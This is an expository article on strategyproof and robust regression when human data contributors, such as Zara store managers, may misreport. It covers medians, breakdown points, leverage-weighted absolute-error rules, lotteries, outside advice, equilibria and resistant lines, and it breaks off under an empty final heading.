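# Robust learning from strategic or untrusted data sources, and what publicly verifiable groups add

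## Who supplies the data, what they can falsify and what is public

Robust learning from strategic or untrusted data sources is the study of how to fit an accurate model when the people, firms or programs that supply its training data may lie. It draws on two older fields, robust statistics and mechanism design. Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay reliable when some records are bad, whatever the cause. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, is the study of rules under which self-interested people do best by telling the truth. The learner, meaning whoever collects the data and fits the model, usually has some information that contributors cannot change by lying, such as which country a contributor is in or that a hundred records all came from one account. How much this information helps is largely a mathematical question, and there are theorems on both the gains and the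 limits.

### Store managers at Zara

A standard example in this literature is the Spanish fashion chain Zara. In the mid-2000s, each store manager received a weekly list of the articles in the central warehouse, without the total stock of each, and sent back the quantity wanted in every size. Warehouse staff then changed the requests, mostly downwards, to fit the stock. *Inventory Management of a Fast-Fashion Retail Network* (Caro and Gallien, 2007) describes this process, which Caro and Gallien worked with Zara to replace. Zara rewarded managers primarily for their own stores' total sales. Caro and Gallien believe that managers therefore often asked for more than they needed, especially when they suspected the warehouse could not supply every store with a best-seller.

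The original source uses the word "believe" for the claim that managers inflated their requests, and it cites a theoretical model of stock rationing that captures the same behaviour, not a count of inflated requests. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) makes the claim more strongly, citing "ample evidence" that many managers manipulated their requests. It takes the example from *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010), which kept the original hedge.

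Zara's store managers also made honest errors. Juan Correa, a graduate student who helped to build the new system, spent two weeks shadowing a store manager in Dallas. He found that orders had no upper limit and that managers often could not predict their sales and did not know what other stores needed, according to MIT News' *Research collaboration and math model guided intern through 'fast fashion' world*. In one of his examples, 300 stores ordered a total of 2,000 pairs of trousers when the warehouse held 1,500. Exaggerated orders, optimism or a shortage of trousers would each produce that gap.

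All of this concerns the old process, in which a request led more or less directly to a shipment. The new process forecast demand from managers' requests and past sales, and an optimisation model then set the shipments. A false request could now distort a fitted model. The developers' later article, *Zara Uses Operations Research to Reengineer Its Global Distribution Process*, reports that the new process increased sales by 3 to 4 percent, based on a controlled field experiment. In a passage quoted by Dekel and colleagues, the same article suggests that Zara might eventually consider formal incentives for accurate forecasts. The system was therefore worth having even though the incentive problem remained unsolved, and nobody has published what the exaggeration cost Zara.

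### The basic model

Theorists reduce the case to a few ingredients. There are n sources. Source i has features xᵢ, which the learner can check, and a value yᵢ, which only the source knows. It reports a value ỹᵢ, true or false, and the learner chooses from some class of functions a function f that fits the points (xᵢ, ỹᵢ). For a store, xᵢ might hold its city and its past sales, and yᵢ the manager's real estimate of next week's demand. In linear regression the learner fits a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, the intercept. Here d will stand for the number of fitted coefficients, intercept included, so that d = 1 means a single number for everybody and d = 2 a straight line. (Chen and colleagues leave the intercept out of the count, which makes their d one smaller.)

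Chen and colleagues assume that source i cares only about the prediction for itself, f(xᵢ), and ideally wants it to equal yᵢ. Its preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that it never prefers the farther of two predictions on the same side of yᵢ. This leaves open how the source compares a prediction that is too high with one that is too low.

This suits a manager who wants the true requirement and pads the request because the warehouse will cut it, but not one who would gladly take any quantity. With the second kind of manager, every rule whose forecast rises with the request rewards exaggeration, so a designer would have to ignore the request or charge for it.

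In Dekel and colleagues' model, a source can hold many records and care about its average error over all of them. Their other example is a search company that hires people to score web pages. An animal lover who rates results for "Jaguar" may give the car maker's site an unfairly low score to lift the pages about the cat, and a car enthusiast may do the reverse. No single score is correct, so the learner tries to fit the average of the raters' real opinions, and a source lies when it reports something other than its own view. Most results on strategic sources likewise guarantee a good fit to the values that the sources truly hold. If store managers sincerely overestimate demand, a rule that makes them report honestly will not correct the error.

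In a related problem, often called strategic classification, people change their features x instead of misreporting their values y, for instance by opening extra credit accounts before they apply for a loan. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) surveys that work and does not cover false values of y. In the basic model, by contrast, x is fixed and sources can lie about y. *Public information* means facts about a source that the learner can check and the source cannot change, so a feature that people can fake at will does not qualify.

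### Careless, self-interested and hostile sources

How well a designer can do depends on why the data is wrong. Random error is the mildest case. If the errors average zero, have equal variance and are uncorrelated, a classical theorem shows that ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared errors, is the best linear unbiased estimator. The designer can collect more data so that the errors tend to cancel.

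A *strategic source* misreports only when doing so brings the outcome closer to what it wants, so a designer can prevent lies by ensuring that the source gains nothing from them. Dekel and colleagues contrast their algorithms, which are meant to discourage false reports, with earlier work on noisy data, which tolerates them. If they succeed, the data will be clean even if every source is self-interested. This approach relies on a strong assumption about motives. For example, a rule that keeps a manager from improving their own store's forecast by lying won't stop a manager who wants to spoil the forecast for a rival branch.

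An *adversarial source* may submit anything, in coordination with others and with full knowledge of the algorithm. Changing its incentives is not an option, so the designer can only limit the damage, and only if such sources are few enough. The usual limit is a *corruption rate* ε, the share of records (or, in some models, of sources) that may be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues consider the adversarial assumption often too pessimistic and place strategic error midway between adversarial error and random noise.

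The ranking is fair as a measure of difficulty, but a guarantee against a harder kind of source does not always cover the easier kinds. A bound proved against adversarial sources also covers strategic and careless ones as long as they stay within the share ε. If every manager in a chain shades the figures a little, all the reports are false, and a theorem that allows for 10 percent bad records does not apply. A guarantee against strategic sources holds in that case but may fail against one saboteur.

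### One false report among five

Suppose five stores sell the same coat and head office wants one weekly forecast for all of them, so d = 1. The managers' true estimates are 8, 9, 10, 12 and 16. The table gives the mean and the median (the middle value) of what they report.

| Reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10, 12, 16 (all honest) | 11 | 10 |
| 8, 9, 10, 12, 41 | 16 | 10 |
| 8, 9, 10, 12, 1,000 | 207.8 | 10 |
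| 8, 9, 10, 12, 0 | 7.8 | 9 |
| 8, 9, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 603.4 | 1,000 |

The manager of the fifth store wants a forecast of 16. The other four reports add up to 39, so a report of 5T − 39 moves the mean to any target T, and a report of 41 moves it to 16. The same manager cannot raise the median. Any report above 10 leaves it unchanged, and a report below 10 lowers it to between 9 and 10, further from 16. Francis Galton criticized the mean for giving "voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, discusses this argument in connection with his 1907 paper "One Vote, One Value", whose examples include a jury setting damages.

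A rule is *strategyproof* if no source can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2016) notes that the median is strategyproof and the mean is not when each source wants the estimate to be close to its own value. The median is also *group strategyproof*, which means that no coalition can misreport so that at least one member gains and none loses. To lift the median above 10, at least three reports must exceed 10. Only two stores have true values that high, so a manager whose true value is 10 or less has to join in, and that manager ends up with a worse forecast. The same argument applies in reverse to pushing the median down. The median minimises the sum of absolute errors, and some regression rules that minimise absolute error also resist misreporting.

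Strategyproofness concerns motives. Statisticians measure what a hostile source can do by the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of arbitrary reports that can push an estimate as far as an attacker likes. One report in five is enough to do this to the mean. An attacker who controls any one of the five reports can move the median no further than 9 or 12, and one who controls two can move it no further than 8 or 16, the ends of the honest range. With three reports, the attacker can move the median anywhere, so the breakdown point is 1/5 for the mean and 3/5 for the median. *Robustness of deepest projection regression functional* (2018) gives the general values for n records as 1/n for the mean and ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n for the median.

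Published breakdown points differ because papers define the term differently. In David Donoho and Peter Huber's 1983 definition, restated in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025), the attacker adds records to the good ones instead of replacing some. Under this definition, the mean of the five stores breaks down when one record in six is the attacker's, and the median when five in ten are. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) defines the breakdown point as the largest share of corrupted records that an estimate can tolerate, which is 2/5 for the median here and 0 for the mean.

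The median's breakdown point approaches 1/2 as the number of records grows, and *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) gives this as the best possible value among equivariant estimators, roughly those that move with the data when all of it shifts. They can't do better because, if half the records are false, those records can be an exact copy of the honest half moved a million units away, and the learner can't tell from the data which half is honest.

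A forecast of 10 coats every week, regardless of the reports, never breaks down and gives nobody a reason to lie, but it may be badly wrong. A third measure is therefore the *approximation ratio*, which is the error of a rule divided by the smallest error that any model in the class could reach, on the worst possible data. On the honest figures, the mean has a sum of squared errors of 40, the lowest possible for any single number, and the median has 45, which is 12.5 percent more. With five stores, the worst case for the median is three that agree on one value and two that agree on another. The median then equals the majority's value, and its squared error is 5/3 of the minimum, so its approximation ratio is 5/3. The ratio depends on how error is measured, and if the designer counts absolute errors instead, the median is itself the best choice and its ratio is 1.

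### Three kinds of trusted structure

The five reports came with no information about who sent them. Head office would normally have some, in three forms that have different uses.

Public attributes, such as a store's country or floor area, let the learner sort sources into *public groups*, which are defined using public information alone. Such groups might allow the learner to fit a line or plane that no coalition of sources can shift in its own favour by misreporting, especially if the groups are *publicly separable*, meaning that a flat boundary in feature space can separate any of the groups from any others.

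The learner may also know which records share a source, even if it knows nothing else about that source. All the records known to come from one source form a *batch*. For example, a manager who requests several hundred articles sends a batch every week. The pattern across a batch might reveal a dishonest source even when no single record looks odd. Unlike a batch, whose trustworthiness depends on one source, a public group mixes sources whose interests may conflict and whose honesty may vary.

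Finally, the learner may have verified a few records, say by auditing a handful of stores. Of the three, only this bears directly on the private values y, and the learner might be able to judge the rest of the data against it. The blog post *Truth in surveying* (2012) raises the idea for a scheme that pays survey respondents according to how well their answers agree with those of others. Respondents who all settled on the same false story would still be paid, so their answers could instead be compared with those of a small set of trusted respondents.

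Head office's own rough forecast belongs to none of these kinds, because it is a guess at the answer and may be wrong. Balkanski and Zhu (2024) study such guesses, which they call advice, in *Strategyproof Learning with Advice*. They judge a rule twice, once assuming the advice is right and once assuming it is as bad as possible.

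## Fitting rules under which honest reporting is the best choice

When five stores share one forecast, taking the median of their reports gives managers no reason to lie. Head office will usually want forecasts that differ between stores, so it will fit a line or plane to public features, but the usual fitting method does give managers a reason to lie. Other methods of fitting lines and planes make honest reporting the best choice. They are somewhat less accurate, and the exact worst-case loss of accuracy has been known since 2026.

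### Why least squares rewards exaggeration

Suppose three stores have floor areas of 100, 200 and 300 square metres, and their managers' true estimates are 10, 16 and 10. The least-squares line is flat at 12, with a sum of squared errors of 24. The manager of the middle store wants a forecast of 16 and can get it by reporting 28, which raises the whole line to 16 and makes the other two forecasts 6 too high. Measured against the true estimates, the sum of squared errors triples to 72.

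In least squares, the prediction for a source moves by a fixed fraction of any change in its report. This fraction, called the record's *leverage*, depends only on the features. The middle store has a leverage of 1/3, so its manager had to add 12 to the report to gain 4. Each outer store has a leverage of 5/6, because changing a report at either end tilts the line most. The leverages always add up to d, the number of coefficients, which is 2 here.

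Dekel and colleagues consider squared error and every other error measure in which each further unit of error adds a larger penalty than the last, with no limit on how large these additions become. Under any of these measures, unless the model is flexible enough to fit any values exactly, there are always true values for which some source gains by lying. A large enough exaggeration moves the prediction in the direction the source wants. If the prediction moves too far, a smaller lie will put it exactly where the source wants it, because the prediction changes continuously with the report.

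Error measures that penalise each extra unit of error less than the one before can also reward misreporting. Suppose the learner picks the single number that minimises the sum of the square roots of the errors, and the true values are 1, 2, 4 and 6. It picks 2. If the source at 6 reports 4 instead, the learner picks 4, which that source prefers. Absolute error lies between measures with rising and falling penalties because it penalises every unit of error equally.

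### Medians with fixed extra values

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which rules for choosing a single number are strategyproof, and Chen and colleagues build on his result. Any strategyproof rule that ignores who sent which report must be a *generalised median*. The designer fixes n + 1 extra values, called phantoms, before seeing any reports, and the rule returns the median of the n reports and the phantoms together. A phantom can be plus or minus infinity.

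The five stores, with true estimates of 8, 9, 10, 12 and 16, need six phantoms, so the forecast is the sixth smallest of eleven values. Some possible choices are:

| Phantoms | Forecast |
|---|---|
| three at −∞, three at +∞ | 10, the ordinary median |
| five at −∞, one at +∞ | 8, the lowest report |
| two at −∞, two at 11, two at +∞ | 11 |
| six at 10 | 10, whatever the stores report |

As with the ordinary median, no manager can gain by lying under any of these rules. Head office can therefore use phantoms to shift the result up or down, or to build in a prior guess. In this one-number setting, every strategyproof rule is also group strategyproof.

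### Minimising absolute errors

The median minimises the sum of absolute errors, which suggests doing the same for a line or plane. Dekel and colleagues proved that this is group strategyproof when each source holds one record and cares only about its own prediction. The set of allowed functions must be convex, meaning that any blend of two allowed functions is also allowed. Linear models satisfy this condition. Chen and colleagues extended the result to rules that minimise

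Σ wᵢ |ỹᵢ − f(xᵢ)| + h(f),

where the weights wᵢ are non-negative and depend only on public features, and h is any convex penalty on the function, such as the penalties that statisticians use to prevent overfitting.

Several functions may share the lowest total, so the rule also needs a fixed tie-break, such as choosing the function with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The choice of tie-break can determine whether a source gains by misreporting. If two sources hold the values 0 and 2, every number between them minimises the absolute error, and the textbook median is the midpoint, 1. The source at 2 can then report 4 and move the midpoint to its true value, 2. A rule that always takes the lower of the two middle values prevents this.

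The proof relies on the constant slope of the absolute error. Suppose a coalition lies. Let f be the fit when its members tell the truth and g the fit when they lie, with everyone else's reports unchanged. If f and g differ, at least one liar must be worse off under g. To see why, assume no liar is worse off.

1. Replace each lie by the liar's prediction under g. This leaves g as the chosen fit, because it lowers the total error of g by at least as much as that of any other function.
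2. Blend f with a little of g. As a liar's prediction moves from its value under f towards its value under g, the true value and the false report both lie ahead of it. A small enough step therefore changes the error against the truth and the error against the lie by the same amount.
3. On the true data f was the best fit, so the step cannot reduce the total error there. By step 2, it cannot reduce the total on the false data either. Total error is convex, so if the first small step towards g brings no improvement, going all the way brings none. Hence f fits the false data as well as g does.
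4. Only the tie-break can now separate them. It chose g over f on the false data. On the true data, f and the blend turn out to be tied, and it chose f over the blend. A strictly convex tie-break cannot make both choices unless f and g are the same function.

Public weights multiply both sides of the comparison in step 2 equally, and the penalty h cancels because it does not depend on the reports. The argument fails if the weights depend on the reports.

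Chen and colleagues also describe an exception that seems to be a mistake. Quantile regression weights errors above and below the line differently, so head office could aim for a forecast that 80 percent of the stores' values fall below. They give 20 data points for which, they say, a source gains under quantile regression at the 40 percent level by reporting 2,000 instead of 7.4. But the quantile error equals |r|/2 + (q − 1/2)r, where r is the residual (the reported value minus the prediction) and q is the chosen level. Summed over the sources, the second term depends on the fitted function only through the total of its predictions, so it is a linear penalty, which their theorem allows. With a fixed tie-break, quantile regression is therefore group strategyproof, and the counterexample probably reflects a numerical slip or the handling of ties.

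### The form that every strategyproof rule takes

Hold everybody else's reports fixed and look at one source. Chen and colleagues show that a regression rule is strategyproof exactly when every source's own prediction has the form

ŷᵢ = median(yᵢ, ℓᵢ, hᵢ),

where yᵢ is the source's report and the bounds ℓᵢ and hᵢ depend on the public features and the other reports, but never on yᵢ. Between the bounds, the source gets exactly what it reports. Outside them, it gets the nearer bound. An honest report therefore always yields the closest prediction available.

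For the fifth of the five stores, the median gives bounds of 9 and 10, so a manager who wants 16 gets 10. Fitting a line to the three stores by minimising absolute errors gives the middle store two bounds of 10, so its report has no effect on its forecast. The outer stores have infinite bounds, and the line always passes through both of their reports. Strategyproof rules can therefore give some sources complete control over their predictions and others none, purely because of their features.

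The formula does not specify how to choose the bounds. All the predictions must lie on one plane, so setting the bounds for a few sources constrains the rest. Chen and colleagues could not solve the resulting equations, and a full description of the strategyproof rules for regression remains an open problem.

Some rules that fit the formula are still open to collusion. With two sources, for example, one such rule draws the line that gives each source the value reported by the other. Neither can affect its own prediction, so neither can gain by lying alone, but if they swap their reports, both get exactly what they want. Rules under which no source influences its own prediction exist for any number of sources. Chen and colleagues note that none of these rules can give an unbiased estimate of the line in the standard model of a true line plus random errors, which makes them poor statistical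 tools.

### The cost in squared error

Fitting rules that make honest reporting the best choice can have a larger squared error than least squares. In 2018, Chen and colleagues could only show that the best approximation ratio, the worst-case ratio of such a rule's squared error to that of least squares, lay between 2 and n, the number of sources. For a chain of 1,000 stores, the best rule's worst-case squared error could therefore have been anywhere from 2 to 1,000 times that of least squares.

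Their lower bound follows from the median formula. Suppose one store is far enough from the others that its leverage is exactly 1/2, and all the others have the value 0. If the distant store's value is Y, the least-squares line has a squared error of Y²/2. Under a strategyproof rule, the other stores' values determine the bounds ℓ and h for the distant store. If h is positive, setting Y = h forces the line through that store's value, and the best such line has a squared error of Y², twice the minimum. If h is zero or negative, setting Y = 1 gives the store a prediction of at most 0, so its squared error alone is at least 1, which is again at least twice the minimum.

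The upper bound of n came from minimising absolute errors with equal weights. This rule can do badly when the sources differ in size. Suppose the forecast is a single coefficient times floor area. One department store has an area of 10 and wants 10 coats, and eleven kiosks with an area of 1 each want none. Minimising absolute errors sets the coefficient to 0, because the kiosks' combined area of 11 exceeds the department store's 10. The department store gets no coats, so the squared error is 100. The least-squares coefficient is about 0.9, with a squared error of 9.9, so the ratio of the two errors is about 10.

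Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) closed the gap in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, showing that the best possible ratio is d + 1, however many sources there are. Their rule multiplies each source's absolute error by √τᵢ, where τᵢ is the leverage of source i, and minimises the sum. In the example, the department store's weight becomes ten times that of a kiosk. The coefficient rises to 1, the squared error is 11, and the ratio falls to 1.1.

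Leverage depends only on public features, so the rule is group strategyproof by Chen and colleagues' theorem. In the proof of the ratio, the n true values are one point in n-dimensional space, and the sets of predictions that a linear model can produce form a flat d-dimensional surface through that space. Let r* be the list of least-squares residuals and r̂ the list of residuals under the new rule. For the three stores with values 10, 16 and 10, r* is (−2, 4, −2), and r̂ is (0, 6, 0) because the new rule also sets the line at 10.

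1. Split r̂ into a part that lies along the surface and a part at right angles to it. No choice of coefficients can change the perpendicular part, which equals r*. By Pythagoras, the squared error of the rule is that of least squares plus the squared length of the part along the surface. For the three stores, 36 = 24 + 12.
2. An error of one unit at source i casts a shadow of length √τᵢ on the surface. The shadow of the whole list r̂ can be no longer than the sum of the separate shadows, W(r̂) = Σ√τᵢ|r̂ᵢ|. Here both lengths are √12, or about 3.46.
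3. The rule chose its coefficients to minimise W, so W(r̂) cannot exceed W(r*), which is about 5.96.
4. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds W(r*) by the square root of the sum of the leverages times the length of r*. The leverages add up to d, so the bound is √d times that length, here √48, or about 6.93.

The part of r̂ along the surface therefore has a squared length of at most d times the least-squares error. Adding the perpendicular part raises the bound to d + 1 times that error. With equal weights, the last step would involve the number of sources instead of the number of coefficients. The researchers had proposed weights that reflect how strongly the model can move each prediction, and ChatGPT derived the d + 1 guarantee, according to the paper's statement on AI use.

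The guarantee is strongest for models with few coefficients. A straight line has a worst-case ratio of 3 however many stores there are, and for the three stores above the actual ratio is 36/24, or 1.5. A model with 50 coefficients has a worst-case ratio of 51. That guarantee is of little use if least squares already fits poorly, but if least squares fits almost perfectly, even 51 times its error may be small.

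### Choosing the rule by lottery

A fitting rule can also be random. In the strictest version, the learner draws one of several strategyproof rules at random without looking at the reports, so no source could gain by lying even if it knew the draw. Huang and colleagues prove that such lotteries cannot improve on d + 1. A weaker condition, *strategyproofness in expectation*, requires only that no source can reduce its expected loss by lying. Whether a rule meets this condition depends on how sources weigh small errors against large ones.

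Suppose first that each source minimises its expected absolute error. For a single number, the best rule returns the mean with probability 1/2 and otherwise a report picked at random. If the fifth store adds 5 to its report of 16, the mean rises by 1 in the store's favour. The rule returns the mean half the time, so the expected gain is 0.5. One time in ten, the rule picks the store's own report, which is now 5 too high, so the expected loss is also 0.5 and the store gains nothing on average by lying. On the honest figures, the rule's expected squared error is 60, or 1.5 times the minimum of 40. That ratio of 1.5 is also the rule's worst case, compared with 2 for the median, but the median can do better on particular data, as it does here with a squared error of 45.

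For larger models, the rule picks b sources at random, where b is about d/2, fits their reports exactly and uses the remaining freedom to minimise the squared error over everybody. The draw favours sets of sources whose features point in different directions. Source i is picked with probability (b/d)τᵢ, and its prediction is then wrong by the full size of any lie it tells. When source i is left out, it still has some influence over its prediction. Averaged over all draws, counting those in which it is picked as zero, this influence is (1 − b/d)τᵢ. Setting b = d/2 makes the possible loss from lying at least as large as the possible gain. For odd d, the rule chooses with equal probability between the whole numbers on either side of d/2. The ratio is then 2 − 1/(⌈d/2⌉ + 1), where ⌈d/2⌉ means d/2 rounded up, and Huang and colleagues prove that no rule of this kind can achieve a lower ratio.

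| Coefficients (d) | Best ratio without a lottery | Best ratio with a lottery, sources minimising absolute error | Best ratio with a lottery, sources minimising squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.67 | 5 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.83 | 11 |

As the last column shows, the whole advantage disappears if sources minimise their expected squared error. The proof uses d + 1 sources whose features force their predictions to add up to zero. If the true values add up to t, the residuals must too. Least squares makes the residuals equal, which gives a total squared error of t²/(d + 1). Suppose one source lowers its report by t. The reports then add up to zero, so a model could fit them exactly, and any rule with a finite ratio must do so. Then the source gradually raises its report back to the truth. For honesty to be optimal at every point, the source's expected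 squared error at the end must equal twice the integral of its expected residual along the path. When the reports add up to s, so do the residuals, so summing over the sources gives twice the integral of s from 0 to t, which is t², or d + 1 times the minimum. The sources follow slightly different paths, and Huang and colleagues remove the discrepancy by averaging over a very large region of possible values. A rule that is strategyproof without a lottery is also strategyproof for sources that minimise squared error, so the same argument shows that the leverage-weighted rule is optimal.

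Squared error is the only exception. If sources minimise any other positive power of the error, some lottery has a guarantee below d + 1, though the proved improvement may be small. For cubed error, the guarantee is about 1 + 0.91d.

In practice, the designer would have to know which kind of loss the sources have. If the fifth store cares about squared error and faces the lottery between the mean and a random report, its best report is about 20 instead of 16. The designer can use the leverage-weighted rule without knowing the kind of loss. That rule also withstands coalitions, which the theorems on lotteries do not cover.

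### Sources that hold several records

So far, each source has held one record. When a source holds several and cares about its average error over all of them, minimising absolute errors is no longer strategyproof, even when fitting a single number. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, one source holds the values 1, 1 and 0, and another holds 0, 0 and 1. The six values are evenly split, and the tie-break picks 0. If the first source misreports its 0 as a 1, the fit becomes 1, which matches two of its true values instead of one and lowers its average error from 2/3 to 1/3.

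Their remedy, *project-and-fit*, makes this move for the source. For each source, the learner finds the function that best fits its records and replaces its values with that function's predictions. The learner then minimises absolute errors over the combined data. Each source's favourite function already enters the final step, so the source has nothing to add by lying. The rule is group strategyproof when fitting a single number or a line through the origin with one feature.

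Project-and-fit has an approximation ratio of 3 for absolute error. At least half the replaced values are at or below the final number, and so are at least half the original values behind each of them. This puts at least a quarter of all the original values at or below the final number, and by symmetry at least a quarter are at or above it. Moving from the best number to the final one therefore brings the fit closer to at least a quarter of the values and takes it further from at most three quarters, which limits the ratio to 3. The ratio can come close to this limit. Suppose two sources hold 101 records each. All of one source's values are 0, while the other has 51 values of 1 and 50 of 0. Project-and-fit treats the second source as if all its values were 1. If the tie-break then favours 1, the total error is 151, against 51 for a forecast of 0. No strategyproof rule without payments can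 guarantee a ratio below 3, even with two sources.

The method fails for a straight line with an intercept. Suppose one source holds the points (0, 0) and (4, 1), and another holds (1, 1) and (2, 0). The first source's points determine the final line, f(x) = x/4, which leaves the second source with an average error of 5/8. If the second source reports its second point as (2, 1), the line becomes flat at 1, and the source's average error on its true points falls to 1/2. Dekel and colleagues give strong evidence, but not a full proof, that for richer classes of functions no rule without payments is both roughly truthful and roughly accurate. This limit is serious because most real contributors hold more than one record.

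### Adding outside advice

The ratio of 3 applies when the learner knows nothing beyond the reports. Head office's own forecast can help, and Balkanski and Zhu add it much as Moulin adds phantoms. After the projection step, their rule inserts extra copies of the forecast into the data and takes the median. For a dataset of N records, the number of copies is N(2 − γ)/(2 + γ), where the designer picks γ between 0 and 2. A smaller γ means more copies, which gives the forecast more weight.

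The ratio is at most 1 + γ if the advice is the best possible number, and at most 1 + 4/γ if the advice is as bad as possible. With γ = 2 there are no copies, and both bounds equal 3. The bounds are 2 and 5 with γ = 1, and 1.5 and 9 with γ = 0.5. The proof again counts how many true values must lie on each side of the result. Correct advice strengthens the quarter used for project-and-fit, and wrong advice weakens it.

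For the five stores, γ = 6/7 gives exactly two copies. If head office's guess is 11, the forecast moves from 10 to 11. If the guess is 100, the forecast moves only to 12, because two copies can shift the median by one place at most. Between the extremes, the ratio rises gradually with the error of the advice. This error is the distance between the advice and the best number, divided by the average absolute error at the best number. Balkanski and Zhu also prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule achieves a better trade-off when there are many sources. The same guarantees hold for fitting a line through the origin with one feature.

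Advice is much less useful in classification. In the version studied, every source labels the same items with 0 or 1, and the learner must choose from a fixed list of labelings. With only two labelings on the list, the median with extra copies gives the same guarantees as before. With three or more, the results are almost all negative. Without advice, a deterministic rule already has a ratio that grows in proportion to the number of sources. Any deterministic rule that does substantially better when the advice is right has an unbounded ratio when the advice is wrong. Lotteries can achieve a ratio of 3 without advice, but any lottery that beats 3 when the advice is good has a ratio that grows with the number of sources when the advice is bad. A designer who cannot be sure of the advice would do better to ignore it in these cases.

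### When the rule can be manipulated

Most regression methods in practical use are not strategyproof, so it matters how badly they perform when every source misreports to its own best advantage. Hossain and Shah (2020), in *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*, study rules, such as least squares, that minimise the sum of errors raised to some power above 1, with or without a convex penalty. They assume that reports must fall within a fixed range and look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of reports from which no source can gain by changing its own report alone.

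An equilibrium always exists, and every equilibrium leads to the same fit, though the reports may differ. In equilibrium, each strategic source either gets exactly the prediction it wants or reports the lowest or highest permitted value. Suppose two sources want 0.4 and 0.5, the learner takes the mean, and reports must lie between 0 and 1. Honest reports would give 0.45, but in equilibrium the sources report 0 and 1, which gives 0.5.

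Hossain and Shah also prove that some strategyproof rule, applied to honest data, would produce the same fit. For the mean, that rule is a generalised median whose phantoms are evenly spaced across the permitted range. The range therefore matters a great deal. Applying the equilibrium condition to the five stores, with the mean as the rule and 0 as the lowest permitted report, gives these results:

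| Highest permitted report | Equilibrium reports from the stores that want 8, 9, 10, 12 and 16 | Forecast | Squared error against true estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0, 0, 10, 20, 20 | 10 | 45 |
| 50 | 0, 0, 0, 10, 50 | 12 | 45 |
| 80 or more | 0, 0, 0, 0, 80 | 16 | 165 |

When the cap on reports is tight, the stores' false reports cancel out and the mean equals what the median would have been. A loose cap lets the store with the highest demand move the mean to the value it wants, because the other stores cannot report demand below zero.

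For estimates of a single number, the squared error in equilibrium can reach a constant multiple of n times the minimum, even if only one source is strategic. For regression without a penalty, the ratio of the error to the minimum has no upper limit. Hossain and Shah give four sources the feature values 0, (1 − ε)/2, (1 + ε)/2 and 1. The middle two have almost the same features, so they must tilt the fitted line to get exactly the predictions they want. This turns a small change near the centre into a large one at the ends, and the squared error is at least 1 + 1/ε² times the minimum. For ε = 0.1 that ratio is at least 101, while under the leverage-weighted rule it never exceeds 3 on the same data.

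Contributors may not reason their way to an equilibrium, but they do seem to respond to the rule they face. In a laboratory experiment by Javier Perote and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues cite, people misreported more under least squares than under a resistant line, a strategyproof rule that fits a line through separate groups of sources.

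## Fitting a line or plane through publicly separated groups

The leverage-weighted rule fits all the sources at once. An older strategyproof method first splits them by a public feature such as floor area, with small values in a left group and large values in a right group. The learner then picks the line whose median residual is zero in both groups. Statisticians call this a *resistant line* because a few outliers hardly move it. Chen and colleagues mention two popular versions. Brown and Mood's puts half of the sources in each group, while John Tukey's uses the outer thirds and ignores the middle third.

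If both groups have an odd number of sources, the resistant line passes through at least one source in each. For each source on the left, the method computes the slopes of the lines to every source on the right and takes their median. The median of these medians is the slope of the resistant line.

Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz (2012) explain in *Strategic behavior in regressions* why a source cannot gain by lying. As with the median, a source whose true value is above the line can move the line only by reporting a value below it, which lowers the line at that source's position, further from the true value. The reverse holds for a source below the line, and a source on the line already has the prediction it wants.

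### Clockwise repeated medians

In *Strategy-Proof Estimators for Simple Regression*, Perote and Perote-Peña (2003) proposed a much larger class of rules, called clockwise repeated medians, and claimed that the people who supply the data cannot manipulate them. Each rule uses two sets of sources, which the learner chooses using only the sources' public features. The resistant line is the special case in which one set lies entirely to the left of the other.

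In general, a source in the first set may have sources from the second set on both sides, so the rule uses angles instead of slopes. For each source in the first set, the learner takes the direction to every source in the second set and measures the clockwise angle from that direction to straight up. The learner then finds the median angle for each source in the first set, and the median of those medians gives the direction of the fitted line.

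The claim covered any two sets with no common member, and any first set contained in the second. Chen and colleagues found a mistake in the proof and a counterexample for each case. In the counterexample without common members, the first set is (1, 0), (3, 1) and (5, 1.9), and the second is (0, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 3). The source at x = 4 has a true value of 3 but can do better by reporting 1.8:

| Source in the first set | Median angle, all honest | Median angle after the lie |
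|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 315° | 301° |
| (3, 1) | 90° | 90° |
| (5, 1.9) | 88.1° | 95.7° |
| **Median of the three** | 90° | 95.7° |
| **Fitted line** | y = 1 | y = 1.4 + 0.1x |

The lie raises the prediction at x = 4 from 1 to 1.8, which is closer to 3. (The formal definition sets the intercept by a further median over the first set. That version gives 1.1 after the lie, which is still an improvement.)

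A lower report can raise the fitted line because the two sets interleave. The lying source is to the left of (5, 1.9), so lowering its value increases the slope of the line between them from −1.1 to 0.1. But it is to the right of (1, 0), so the same lie reduces the slope of the line between those two points. The effect of a report on the fitted line therefore depends on which source in the first set has the median angle, and the lie changes which source that is.

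Chen and colleagues recover group strategyproofness in three cases: when some value of x separates the two sets, when the sets are identical, and when the sets are disjoint and one contains a single source. In the third case, the line always passes through the single source's report, so that source is close to a dictator. When the sets are identical, the line can fit badly. If all six sources belong to both sets, the rule returns either the rising line y = x − 1 or the falling line y = 4 − x, depending on which of the two middle angles the learner takes. With identical sets and an even number of sources, the left half of the sources always lie on the line or on one side of it, and the right half lie on the line or on the other side.

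### Regrouping the same six sources

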